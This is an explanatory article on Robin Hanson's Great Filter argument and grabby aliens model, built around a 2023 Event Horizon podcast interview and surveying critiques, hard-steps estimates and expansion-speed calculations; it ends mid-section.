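# Robin Hanson on grabby aliens and the Great Filter: the 2023 Event Horizon interview

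## The interview and the Great Filter argument

"Grabby Aliens The Worst Case Scenario With Robin Hanson" is a July 2023 episode of *Event Horizon*, an interview series on science and space hosted by the science fiction author and futurist John Michael Godier. In it, Godier and the economist Robin Hanson discuss whether an expanding alien civilization could be on its way to Earth. The episode draws on two pieces of Hanson's work. The Great Filter, from the 1990s, is an argument about why the universe looks lifeless and what that implies for humanity's future. The grabby aliens model, developed more than twenty years later, is a statistical account of civilizations that spread fast, visibly change the space they occupy and keep new civilizations from arising there.

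Godier describes the episode in four sentences on the podcast's page, *John Michael Godier's Event Horizon*, and links to Hanson's grabby aliens website. He writes that aliens may be coming and that "we would never see them coming". He presents grabby aliens as a continuation of the Great Filter, and says the first civilization to expand will keep going until it has taken most or all of the usable space in the universe. His description does not mention artificial intelligence. The podcast covers a wide range of subjects, and other guests from the same period include the Voyager project scientist Linda Spilker, the Harvard researcher Avi Loeb on metal spherules from the sea floor, and a machine learning engineer on whether ChatGPT will replace workers.

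Hanson's press list, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates the interview to July 20, 2023. It also includes more than forty other interviews and articles on aliens from the preceding three years or so. The order of the podcast's episodes fits that date. The next episode is a conversation with Representative Tim Burchett about upcoming UFO hearings in Congress, and the one after it covers the testimony. Witnesses testified on July 26, according to the printed record in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2023).

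Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University, which is an unusual job for a central figure in this subject. The university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He has spent much of his career on prediction markets, in which people bet on the answers to questions and the prices serve as forecasts. He also coined the phrase "the Great Filter".

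### From the Fermi paradox to the filter

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the huge number of places where life could arise and the absence of any visible sign of other civilizations. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 by asking where everyone was, according to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Distance alone does not seem to explain the absence. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time a technological civilization would need to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's thin disk is about 10 billion years old, which is 100 times as long as even the slowest of those expansions would take.

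In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) turned this puzzle into an argument about humanity's prospects. (The essay is dated 1998 at its head and 1996 at its foot.) He argues that life on Earth has moved into every niche it could reach, and that a few willing individuals can open a new one, whatever the rest of their species prefers. If travel between the stars is feasible, then some descendants of any competitive population will probably attempt it, and those who do will come to outnumber those who stay at home. Hanson expects the result to be visible, because colonists who turned asteroids into solar collectors, or took stars apart for material, would change how those stars look from far away. Yet astronomers explain what they see, from the planets to distant galaxies, by ordinary lifeless physics.

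From this Hanson concludes that no civilization has begun such an expansion anywhere from which the evidence would already have reached Earth. Something must stop nearly all dead matter from ever getting that far, and he calls that something the Great Filter. His essay sets out the path in nine steps, which he does not regard as complete:

1. a suitable star system, organic chemicals included
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
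3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. animals with large brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonization

Biologists have plausible accounts of how each of the early transitions happened, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how the last one will. Hanson argues that these accounts cannot all be right, so at least one of the transitions must be far less likely than it looks.

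Suppose, for illustration, that 10²⁰ planets are in view and none has produced a visible civilization. Let *p* be the chance that a given planet gets through every step. The expected number of visible civilizations is then *N* = 10²⁰ × *p*, and if planets succeed or fail independently, the chance of seeing none is about *e*⁻ᴺ. If *p* were 10⁻¹⁹, *N* would be 10, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. So *p* is very likely around 10⁻²⁰ or less.

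But *p* is also the product of the chances of passing each step in turn. If the chance of passing all the steps behind humanity is 10⁻¹⁰, then about ten billion of those planets should have reached something like the human stage, and none went on to expand. The chance of going from that stage to expansion would then be roughly 10⁻¹⁰ as well.

The same arithmetic shows why many popular explanations of the silence are inadequate. *The Sustainability Solution* proposes that intelligent civilizations may not be able to sustain exponential growth, and other writers have suggested that advanced societies turn peaceful or blow themselves up. Any of these could be true of most civilizations. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even then, ten thousand of the ten billion worlds above would go on to expand.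 A social explanation has to hold almost without exception, across species that have never met, and Hanson finds no good reason in social science to expect one that does.

He therefore puts most of the filter in biology, in the steps "we understand the least about". He counts about nine hard steps, meaning necessary evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. He adds two more steps, having the right kind of planet and star and getting through humanity's near future. If the chance of passing each step were one in a hundred on average, the chance of passing all eleven would be 10⁻²², which is enough to account for the billion trillion or so stars in view. Hanson does not claim that the filter is spread evenly. If it were, humanity would have passed ten of the eleven steps and would have a 1% chance of passing the last.

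### Why life on Mars would be bad news

On Hanson's argument, the discovery of life elsewhere should worry people, although most would welcome it, because the empty sky fixes the total size of the filter. If one step turns out to be easy, the remaining steps must be harder.

In the same example, suppose someone had assigned a probability of 10⁻¹² to the origin of life and 10⁻⁸ to everything between the first cell and humanity. The product is 10⁻²⁰, which would account for the whole filter and leave none of it ahead of us. If a probe then found microbes on Mars that had arisen independently, 10⁻¹² would be untenable, because life would have started twice around one star. If the real figure were nearer one in ten, the other eleven factors of ten would have to come from later steps in our past or from steps still to come.

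How much probability should shift to a future filter depends on what one believed beforehand. If someone thought the bulk of the filter was equally likely to lie in the origin of life, the long stretch from cells to people, or the future, ruling out the origin of life would raise the chance that it lies ahead from one in three to one in two. Fossils of complex Martian animals would be worse news, since they would make much of the middle stretch look easy too.

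In 1996 a team of scientists reported possible traces of past life in a Martian meteorite, and Hanson's essay works through what such life would imply. It would be bad news only if it began separately from life on Earth and the two planets did not share some rare favourable environment. If microbes had travelled from one planet to the other, little would change. If life began before the Solar System existed and drifted here, that could even help the optimist's case, since the early hard steps would have had perhaps ten billion years to happen. Radio signals from another civilization would be worse news than independent life on Mars, because they would show that life can get through every step up to radio technology, and the news would be worse the nearer the source was.

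The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide audience. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. A version for the *Boston Globe*, *The dread planet*, ran on the day NASA's Phoenix lander was due to touch down on Mars. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," Bostrom wrote.

The "bad news" in this argument is that humanity's descendants are less likely to ever spread visibly through space. Extinction would prevent them from spreading, but they could also survive for a very long time around one star if travel between the stars is much harder than it looks, a possibility Hanson mentions. A permanent ban on colonization would have the same effect.

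### Does honest uncertainty remove the puzzle?

The main objection to this argument is that nobody had good grounds to expect many detectable civilizations in the first place. Sandberg and colleagues made this case at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was a research associate until it closed in 2024. They criticize how people use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, *N*, by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. Authors usually enter a single best guess for each factor, which treats every guess as certain. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this false certainty creates the Fermi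 paradox.

In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold 100 civilizations. On those figures, the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time. The average over all the draws is still 100 civilizations because a minority of the galaxies are very crowded, but the median is only about nine. A few low factors in the same draw are enough to leave a galaxy empty.

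The real factors are far less certain than those in the toy example, and the origin of life is the least certain. Sandberg and colleagues model it as a rate per unit of volume and time, multiplied by the volume of suitable chemical material and the time available. The time is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand and the volume by at least 10²⁰. The rate is even more uncertain, because the chance that a large molecule assembles itself at random falls exponentially with its size, so a small uncertainty about the size required makes the rate extremely uncertain. They put the total uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. Their model centres the distribution on one origin of life per habitable planet, which favours the other side, and gives it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

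With that in place, the mean for *N* is 27 million civilizations and the median is 0.32. Before accounting for astronomical observations, the probability that humanity is alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The next step is to include what astronomers have failed to find, and the effect depends heavily on which non-detection is used.

| Evidence taken into account by Sandberg and colleagues | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
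|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 18 parsecs (about 59 light years) | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilization has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

These figures rest on judgment, especially the 50 orders of magnitude. If chemists could rule out extremely low rates for the origin of life, that would remove the tail that accounts for most of the chance that we are alone. Another estimate by Sandberg and colleagues provides a partial check. They recombined the published guesses for each Drake factor at random, with no special treatment of life's origin, and still found a 30% chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty. For the whole observable universe, that method gives 10%, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 20%, which is much weaker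 support.

Hanson's arithmetic survives. Sandberg and colleagues do not dispute that the probabilities of the steps from dead matter to a visible civilization may multiply to a minuscule number; they say that we should have thought so all along. His claim that the silence shows some discipline is mistaken does not survive, because a biologist who admits to not knowing how hard life's origin was, to within a hundred orders of magnitude, has nothing to retract. The last row of the table also depends on Hanson's premise that civilizations tend to spread. Without it, the silence changes the estimates only modestly.

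The case for alarm about the future is also much weaker. When evidence lowers the estimate of a product of several factors, the most uncertain factors account for most of the reduction. In the model of Sandberg and colleagues, the empty sky lowers the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilization by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the empty sky is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. Hanson already placed most of the filter in biology, so his view is closer to theirs than the alarming form of his argument suggests.

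The Mars argument holds up better than one might expect, because the reassurance depends on ignorance about the past. Sandberg and colleagues say this reassurance fails if the uncertainty about past steps shrinks below seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable is radically uncertain. Finding independent microbes on Mars would remove a large part of the ignorance about the past. Reassurance would then have to come from later transitions, such as those to complex cells and intelligence, which biologists are also unsure about.

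## Why humanity seems to have appeared early

The Great Filter argument is about how unlikely the path to an expanding civilization is. The grabby aliens model starts from the related question of when civilizations should appear. One influential account of evolution implies that almost all of them should appear long after today, so humanity's arrival 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang looks strangely early.

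### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that account in 1983. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues recount in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Carter compared three lengths of time: the roughly 5 billion years that humans took to appear on Earth, the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun will burn steadily, and the unknown average time that intelligent life takes to evolve. If that average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence, since Carter saw no connection between biology and the rate at which stars burn. He concluded that the average is much longer. Intelligent life then never appears on most planets, but because of a selection effect, anyone who wonders about it must live on one of the exceptions.

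*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends the claim that unrelated timescales rarely match. Of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of Earth's one-year orbit. But the comparison supports Carter's argument only if biological and planetary timescales are unrelated, which his critics deny.

Carter explained the long average by hard steps, which he describes in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a step has an average waiting time of 100 billion years. The chance that it happens within one billion years is about 1%, and within two billion years about 2%. If two such steps must happen in sequence, doubling the time roughly doubles the chance for each and so quadruples the chance for both. In general, if *n* hard steps have average waiting times *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the chance of completing them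 all by time *t* is approximately

*P*(*t*) ≈ *t*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The factor *n*! is the number of orders in which the steps could occur, only one of which counts. The approximation holds when *t* is much shorter than each waiting time.

The model also predicts when the steps happened on the rare planets that completed them. Each step was about equally likely to happen at any moment in the habitable period, provided that the order was right. The dates are therefore like *n* points scattered at random along a line. On average, they divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left after the final step. A step's difficulty makes no difference, so on the successful planets, a step with an average wait of a trillion years takes no longer on average than one with an average wait of 100 billion. Individual gaps vary a lot, typically by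 nearly as much as their average length.

Life's early start on Earth therefore does not show that life starts easily. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes this point about the first life, which appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of heavy meteorite bombardment. If later steps were hard, only planets where life began early enough would have observers.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that researchers have applied the mathematics of the hard-steps model to cancer since 1953, with cells in place of planets. A cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and each would on average take far longer than a human lifetime. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway, because the body has some 30 trillion cells in which it could start.

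### Estimating the number of steps

Carter at first allowed for only one or two hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) quotes his two candidates, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". With three or more hard steps, humans would probably have appeared near the very end of the available time, but Carter thought Earth had another 5 billion years. Later climate models reduced that to between one and two billion years, at least for land plants, which allows for more hard steps.

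Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from two gaps in Earth's habitable period. They put that period at about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion still to come. If the remaining time is an average gap, then 5.4 / (*n* + 1) = 1.1, and *n* is about 3.9. The same calculation using the 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing gives 12.5. They choose 6 as a central value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Estimates in earlier studies mostly fall between 3 and 9.

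A single gap is weak evidence, because gaps vary so much. If there were only one hard step, it would have a 20% chance of falling in the last 1.1 billion years. If there were twelve, the chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left after the last one would be about 6%. The other gap, the time life took to appear, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years, which gives values of *n* from 26 down to about 6. Hanson and colleagues note that *n* would be higher if some hard steps happened before Earth formed, with life arriving from elsewhere, or if some still lie ahead. Long unavoidable delays would make it lower.

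### The puzzle and the proposed deadline

Under the power law, planets that stay habitable longer are far more likely to produce advanced life. With *n* = 6, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth has 100⁶, or a trillion, times Earth's chance. The formula holds only while the longer-lived planet's chance is also small. If Earth's chance were 10⁻¹⁵, the other planet's would be one in a thousand. If Earth's were 10⁻¹⁰, the formula would give an impossible probability of 100, and the true chance would be close to 1.

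Small stars burn slowly. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these longer-lived stars remain habitable, most advanced life should appear there, in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues test this by adding up the chances over all planets, taking into account when stars form and how long they last. They assume that the formation of stars suitable for life peaked about 12 billion years after the Big Bang, since frequent nearby explosions made the early universe dangerous. An earlier peak would make the puzzle only modestly weaker. Even with tight limits on how long planets stay habitable, humanity comes out fairly early:

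| Hard steps | Longest time a planet stays habitable | Share of advanced life that appears before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 12.4% |

Being in the first tenth is not very surprising, but the puzzle becomes serious if some planets last much longer. If the limit on planet lifetimes is above a trillion years, humanity falls within the first 1% for almost any choice of the other parameters.

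This calculation assumes that the appearance of one civilization does not affect whether others appear later, an assumption Hanson and colleagues drop. If grabby civilizations exist, they will eventually fill the universe and prevent the civilizations that would otherwise have arisen around small stars trillions of years from now. Without those late arrivals, humanity's date is ordinary among the dates that remain. Future aliens would not have caused humans to evolve early.

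### Steps that had to wait for the environment

In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, many-celled animals and humans. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which they accept fits the hard-steps model. This fit is only modest support for the model, because the model makes gaps equal only on average and some researchers have used even spacing to judge which candidates qualify.

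The main reason to think these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations for this other than improbability. One is that a step happened several times and most of the evidence disappeared. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves, well over a billion years ago. They now know of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody could tell.

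The other explanation is that the first success prevented later ones. The first oxygen-producing bacteria may have outcompeted any rivals still developing the same chemistry. The oxygen these bacteria released also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues use the history of the atmosphere to explain why humans took so long to appear. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but even they probably could not have appeared until about 2.2 billion years ago. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for them late, and Carter was wrong to treat the planet as an unchanging background.

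Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. If oxygen rarely builds up on a planet like Earth, its rise was a geological hard step.

Their proposal removes the earliness puzzle only if no hard steps are left. Hanson and colleagues had already allowed for delays, which reduce the time available but leave the power law in place. If Earth spent 4 billion of its 5.4 billion habitable years on unavoidable waiting, a planet that lasts 100 times as long would have about 380 times as much usable time after the same delay, so each remaining hard step would favour it even more. If no hard steps remain, the power law no longer applies. Most suitable planets would produce intelligent life soon after the waiting ended, and trillions of extra years would add little to their chances. Hanson would then have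 to attribute the filter to the rarity of planets like Earth or place it in the future.

### Red dwarfs

The puzzle would also disappear if the longest-lived stars had no inhabitants. These are red dwarfs, the smallest stars, which make up about three quarters of all stars. Many of their planets may always have the same side facing the star, and flares or the early loss of an atmosphere could make them hostile to life. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) reports that, if the hard-steps model is right, humans would be unlikely to find themselves around a yellow star like the Sun unless planets with a permanent day side are uninhabitable.

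In *Solar Hegemony*, the astronomer David Kipping (2025) tried to explain why humanity lives both around a Sun-like star and in the first 0.1% of the period in which stars will shine. He simulated a million stars and compared two explanations. Either stars below some mass never have observers, or planets stop being able to produce observers long before their stars die. The evidence favoured an explanation of this kind over luck by a factor of about 1,600. The second explanation alone did not fit the facts well, so Kipping concludes that some low-mass stars never have observers. When he combined both explanations, the mass cutoff was above 0.45 solar masses with 95% confidence, which would rule out about three quarters of all stars.

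Kipping's comparison does not include a deadline set by aliens, so the factor of 1,600 counts against luck but not against Hanson's explanation. A deadline would take away the extra time that red dwarfs have, but they would still outnumber other stars, so it would remain mildly surprising that humanity orbits a yellow star.

Hanson and colleagues reply that resolving the puzzle this way would require ruling out red dwarf planets almost entirely. The puzzle remained even when they assumed that planets around larger stars were much more likely to be habitable. They also argue that the usual objections assume advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, which may be common, would avoid most of the problems.

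Short-lived planets are a more serious alternative than this reply suggests. Kipping cites geological estimates that a planet like Earth can support observers for only 5 to 10 billion years, regardless of what happens to its star. At the upper end of that range, and under the most favourable settings, the calculation by Hanson and colleagues could place humanity in roughly the first tenth of arrivals even with six hard steps. That is hardly early enough to require aliens as an explanation.

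### Humanity as a random sample

Hanson and colleagues also assume that humanity has some chance of producing a grabby civilization, and that its place and time are typical of where and when such civilizations begin. They say this holds even if humans never expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet who judges that they could jump 1.3 metres, compared with half a metre on Earth, has learned something about its gravity without jumping.

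In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Walter Barta (2023) objects that this reasoning recreates the puzzle it was meant to solve. If humans are a random sample of all observers, the absence of observers around red dwarfs needs an explanation. But grabby civilizations would fill most of the universe, so a random observer should probably belong to one of them. Humans do not, which makes them early compared with grabby aliens too.

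Hanson and colleagues avoid this by comparing humanity only with civilizations that have just arisen and can see that they are outside any grabby volume. Barta thinks this choice is arbitrary, because if people can exclude grabby aliens on the grounds that they know they are not grabby aliens, they can also exclude the inhabitants of red dwarf systems, and then there is no puzzle. This is a strong objection to treating earliness as direct evidence for grabby aliens, because the conclusion depends on a comparison group that cannot be determined from the data.

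Barta also considers whether grabby civilizations might contain few or no conscious observers, perhaps because they consist of unconscious machines. The forum post *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* similarly suggests that most civilizations accidentally create an artificial optimizer that eliminates all sentient life and keeps the available energy for itself, so most sentient beings in civilizations live in young ones. That would explain humanity's position, but it requires a large additional assumption about what civilizations become.

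In an April 2022 post, Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended the grabby aliens model and examined how much its conclusions depend on the rule for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories with more observers like us. Using this rule, Cook found it almost certain that many grabby civilizations will exist in the region that light leaving Earth can still reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from some group of observers who actually exist, which favours theories in which observers like us are a large share of that group. When Cook took the group to be civilizations that have not yet expanded, he was about 85% confident that there will be no grabby civilizations in the same region. He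 says that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this second rule, so he did not reproduce their conclusion.

Cook also objects that Hanson and his coauthors change the comparison group partway through. They compare humanity with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth when they estimate *n* from the time Earth has left, but with civilizations on planets of all lifespans when they argue that humanity is early.

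In a reply that July, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson says that Cook's result comes largely from his starting assumptions, which favour few hard steps and short-lived planets. Hanson's paper had already accepted these as other ways to resolve the puzzle. In Hanson's example, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long as another is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization if there is one hard step, and 16 million times as likely if there are two (his post gives eight million, apparently by mistake). Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is then strong evidence against long-lived ones, unless a deadline prevents civilizations from appearing in the extra time.

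Cook answered that a deadline cancels only part of this advantage. If planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline comes at 20 billion, an old planet could have 15 billion years, three times as long as one that lasts 5 billion. With six hard steps, it would be 729 times as likely to complete them all. But he accepted that there are reasons besides timing to expect more than three hard steps, and that he had neglected them in his starting assumptions.

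Hanson and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their calculations. The Sun formed 9.2 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a star that already hosts a civilization. If planets can last more than about 20 billion years and there are more than about four hard steps, fewer than 10% of such stars should be as young as the Sun. They take this as a reason to prefer fewer hard steps or to suppose that life began around an older star and travelled here. Fewer hard steps would also make humanity's early appearance less puzzling, which would leave less for the deadline to explain.

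## How grabby civilizations spread and why none are visible

The deadline in this argument comes from a simple model. In any small region of space, roughly the size of a galaxy, a grabby civilization may originate at random. The chance that one has done so by time *t* after the Big Bang is (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, where *n* depends on the number of hard steps and *k* sets the timescale. This is the same kind of power law as on a single planet. Every grabby civilization expands in all directions at the same constant speed, visibly changing its territory and preventing others from originating there. It stops when it meets a neighbour, and Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether the two then fight or agree on a border.

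The expansion of the universe would gradually slow a coasting spacecraft relative to the galaxies around it. Settlers avoid this by stopping along the way, building new craft from local material and setting off again at full speed. Hanson and colleagues compare the frontier to an aeroplane, whose speed depends on its engines and the air around it rather than on how it took off.

To simulate the model, they scatter 100 million candidate origins at random through a box of space and draw their dates from the power law. Starting with the earliest, they discard any candidate that an existing civilization would already have reached. Only *n* changes the pattern of the surviving origins. Halving the speed of expansion just halves the distances between them, and changing *k* stretches or shrinks all the dates.

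### Setting the three parameters

Hanson and colleagues estimate the power *n* from Earth's history, with 6 as the middle estimate, and the timescale *k* from the date humanity appeared. A simulation produces dates in arbitrary units, which they convert to years by treating 13.8 billion years as a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin. That would be the median origin date if humanity were halfway through the order of arrival, but most origins would come later if humanity were in the first tenth. Nobody knows humanity's place in the order, so they treat every place as equally likely and average the results. For *n* of 3 or more, this determines the rate of origins to within a factor of about two.

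The only evidence for how fast grabby civilizations expand is that astronomers see no alien territory. Hanson explains the empty sky by arguing that fast-moving civilizations are visible only briefly before they arrive. Without that explanation, the empty sky would seem to count against the whole model. In a January 2021 post, *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, he reported that in his simulations about 40% of the universe was already occupied, on average, when a grabby civilization began.

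### How much warning would there be?

Suppose space is not expanding and a civilization sets out from one billion light years away. Its light takes one billion years to reach Earth. Settlers travelling at half the speed of light take two billion years, so they are visible for one billion years before they arrive. At nine tenths of light speed, they take 1.11 billion years and are visible for about 0.11 billion. In general, they are visible for *D*/*v* − *D*/*c* before they arrive, where *D* is the distance, *v* the settlers' speed and *c* the speed of light.

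Even 110 million years of visibility is hundreds of times longer than our species has existed, so the episode's claim that we would never see the settlers coming is better understood as a claim about odds than taken literally. At nine tenths of light speed, they are visible for only the last tenth of their journey, so someone who looks up at a random moment during it will probably see nothing.

The selection effect makes an empty sky even more likely. Humanity could arise as an independent civilization only if no grabby civilization began at a place and time from which its settlers could have reached Earth by now. If settlers spread at a fraction *v* of light speed, this rules out *v*³ of all the places and times from which light could have reached Earth, because a sphere that grows at speed *v* has *v*³ times the volume of one that grows at the speed of light. Only the remaining 1 − *v*³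 could contain the origin of a grabby civilization that we can see.

The chance of seeing no grabby civilizations follows from two formulas in Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021). Let *A* be the number of grabby civilizations expected to begin in all the places and times whose light could have reached us, before allowing for the selection effect, and let *v* be their expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The share of the universe still unoccupied is *e* to the power −*Av*³, and the expected number of visible civilizations is *A*(1 − *v*³). If half the universe is unoccupied, *Av*³ is about 0.69. At half light speed, *A* is 5.5 and the expected number of visible civilizations is 4.9, so the chance of seeing none is under 1%.

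| Speed as a share of light speed | Warning from one billion light years away | Share of potential origins whose settlers would already be here | Chance of an empty sky if half the universe is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 330 million years | 42% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 110 million years | 73% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 97% | 98% |

This is why Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, must be fast. The physicist S. Jay Olson had earlier estimated their speed from the same evidence. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, an empty sky is very unlikely at speeds below a third of light speed and becomes more likely than not only above about three quarters. They summarize the result as "over half of lightspeed", which is better read as a lower limit than as a best guess. Half light speed is reasonably compatible with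 what we see only if much less of the universe is occupied. If a fifth were occupied, the chance of an empty sky at that speed would be 21%.

Better telescopes would not help much in finding grabby civilizations, because a visible one would usually look enormous in the sky. A sphere one billion light years away would look as wide as the full moon once its radius reached about 4 million light years. Expanding at half the speed of light, it would reach that size in about 9 million years, less than 1% of the time it would be in view. If its galaxies looked clearly different from others, people would have noticed it long ago.

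In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a blog post from January 2021, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumes that alien civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light and concludes that a search for them could succeed only during a tiny window. At half that speed, they would be visible before they arrived for as long as they had already been traveling unseen. Aaronson notes that a reader of the blog, Daniel Varga, proposed the same explanation for the empty sky in a 2008 comment, and he credits Hanson with turning it into a model that can be fitted to data.

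Aaronson asks whether it is a coincidence that civilizations are competing for the universe just when matter and dark energy, which drives galaxies apart, contribute similar amounts to its total energy. In 2007 Bousso and colleagues tried to explain the amount of dark energy by the conditions that observers need. Their explanation works only if civilizations flourish mainly in the present era, and a deadline set by grabby aliens would be one reason they do.

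### What the model predicts

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now occupy 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Their more detailed results for two scenarios are below, with ranges that cover the middle half of all grabby civilizations.

| | *n* = 6, half light speed | *n* = 12, three quarters of light speed |
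|---|---|---|
| Origin date, after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Share of the universe occupied at that date | 17 to 68% | 19 to 71% |
| Time from origin until it meets another | 0.5 to 2.2 billion years | 0.2 to 0.9 billion years |
| Time from origin until it sees another | none | none to 0.4 billion years |

The last row includes civilizations that can see others from the start. They make up more than three quarters of the total in the slower scenario, which is another sign that expansion at half light speed fits poorly with the fact that we see no others.

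The meeting times hold only if humanity's descendants also expand and meet the others partway. If our descendants stay at home, the wait is roughly twice as long.

Hanson and colleagues count about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.26 billion light years across. At that density, with one civilization per million galaxies, civilizations would typically be about 800 million light years apart. Their full range, one civilization per 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, gives spacings of about 370 million to 2.5 billion light years. Most of these galaxies are small, and the Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average ones.

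These estimates rely on a power law that only approximates how the rate of origins changes as stars form and die. The approximation is worst if humanity is among the earliest grabby civilizations, and an empty sky is evidence that humanity is early, because early civilizations have fewer others to see. Hanson and colleagues say their longer waiting times and larger territories are less trustworthy for this reason.

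### How many quiet civilizations?

Most civilizations may never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues let *R* be the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one, so a civilization like ours has a 1 in *R* chance of expanding. The model gives the density of grabby civilizations, and multiplying it by an assumed *R* gives the density of quiet ones.

With *n* = 6 and expansion at light speed, *R* must exceed about 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way. At half light speed, the threshold is eight times lower, a little over 1,000. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If there is one grabby civilization per million average galaxies, and the Milky Way counts as a thousand average galaxies, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one. There would have to be about a thousand quiet civilizations per grabby one for us to expect one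 in our galaxy.

A neighbour active now is much less likely, because it would have to exist at the same time as us. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, *R* must exceed ten million at light speed, or about 2.5 million at half light speed. If they last only 100,000 years, these figures are ten times higher.

A higher chance of humanity becoming grabby therefore implies a lower chance of finding neighbours. Giving humanity a 10% chance of becoming grabby means assuming that *R* is 10. If grabby civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the expected number of other civilizations in the Milky Way's entire past is then less than 0.01. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median answer for *R* was about 2.5, which is even more optimistic about humanity's expansion. Finding the ruins of another civilization in our galaxy would suggest that *R* is in the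 thousands or higher, and that humanity has little chance of expanding.

A small chance of expanding does not necessarily mean extinction, but Hanson and colleagues point out that in many futures where humanity does not expand, it is unable to. The calculation also depends on grabby civilizations existing at about the predicted density. If there are none, it sets no limit on the number of quiet ones.

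### What a search would tell us

Olson and Ord examine how a survey of the sky should change estimates of *q*, the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand (equivalent to 1/*R*), and *v*, the greatest practical speed of expansion. They use the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers in our position.

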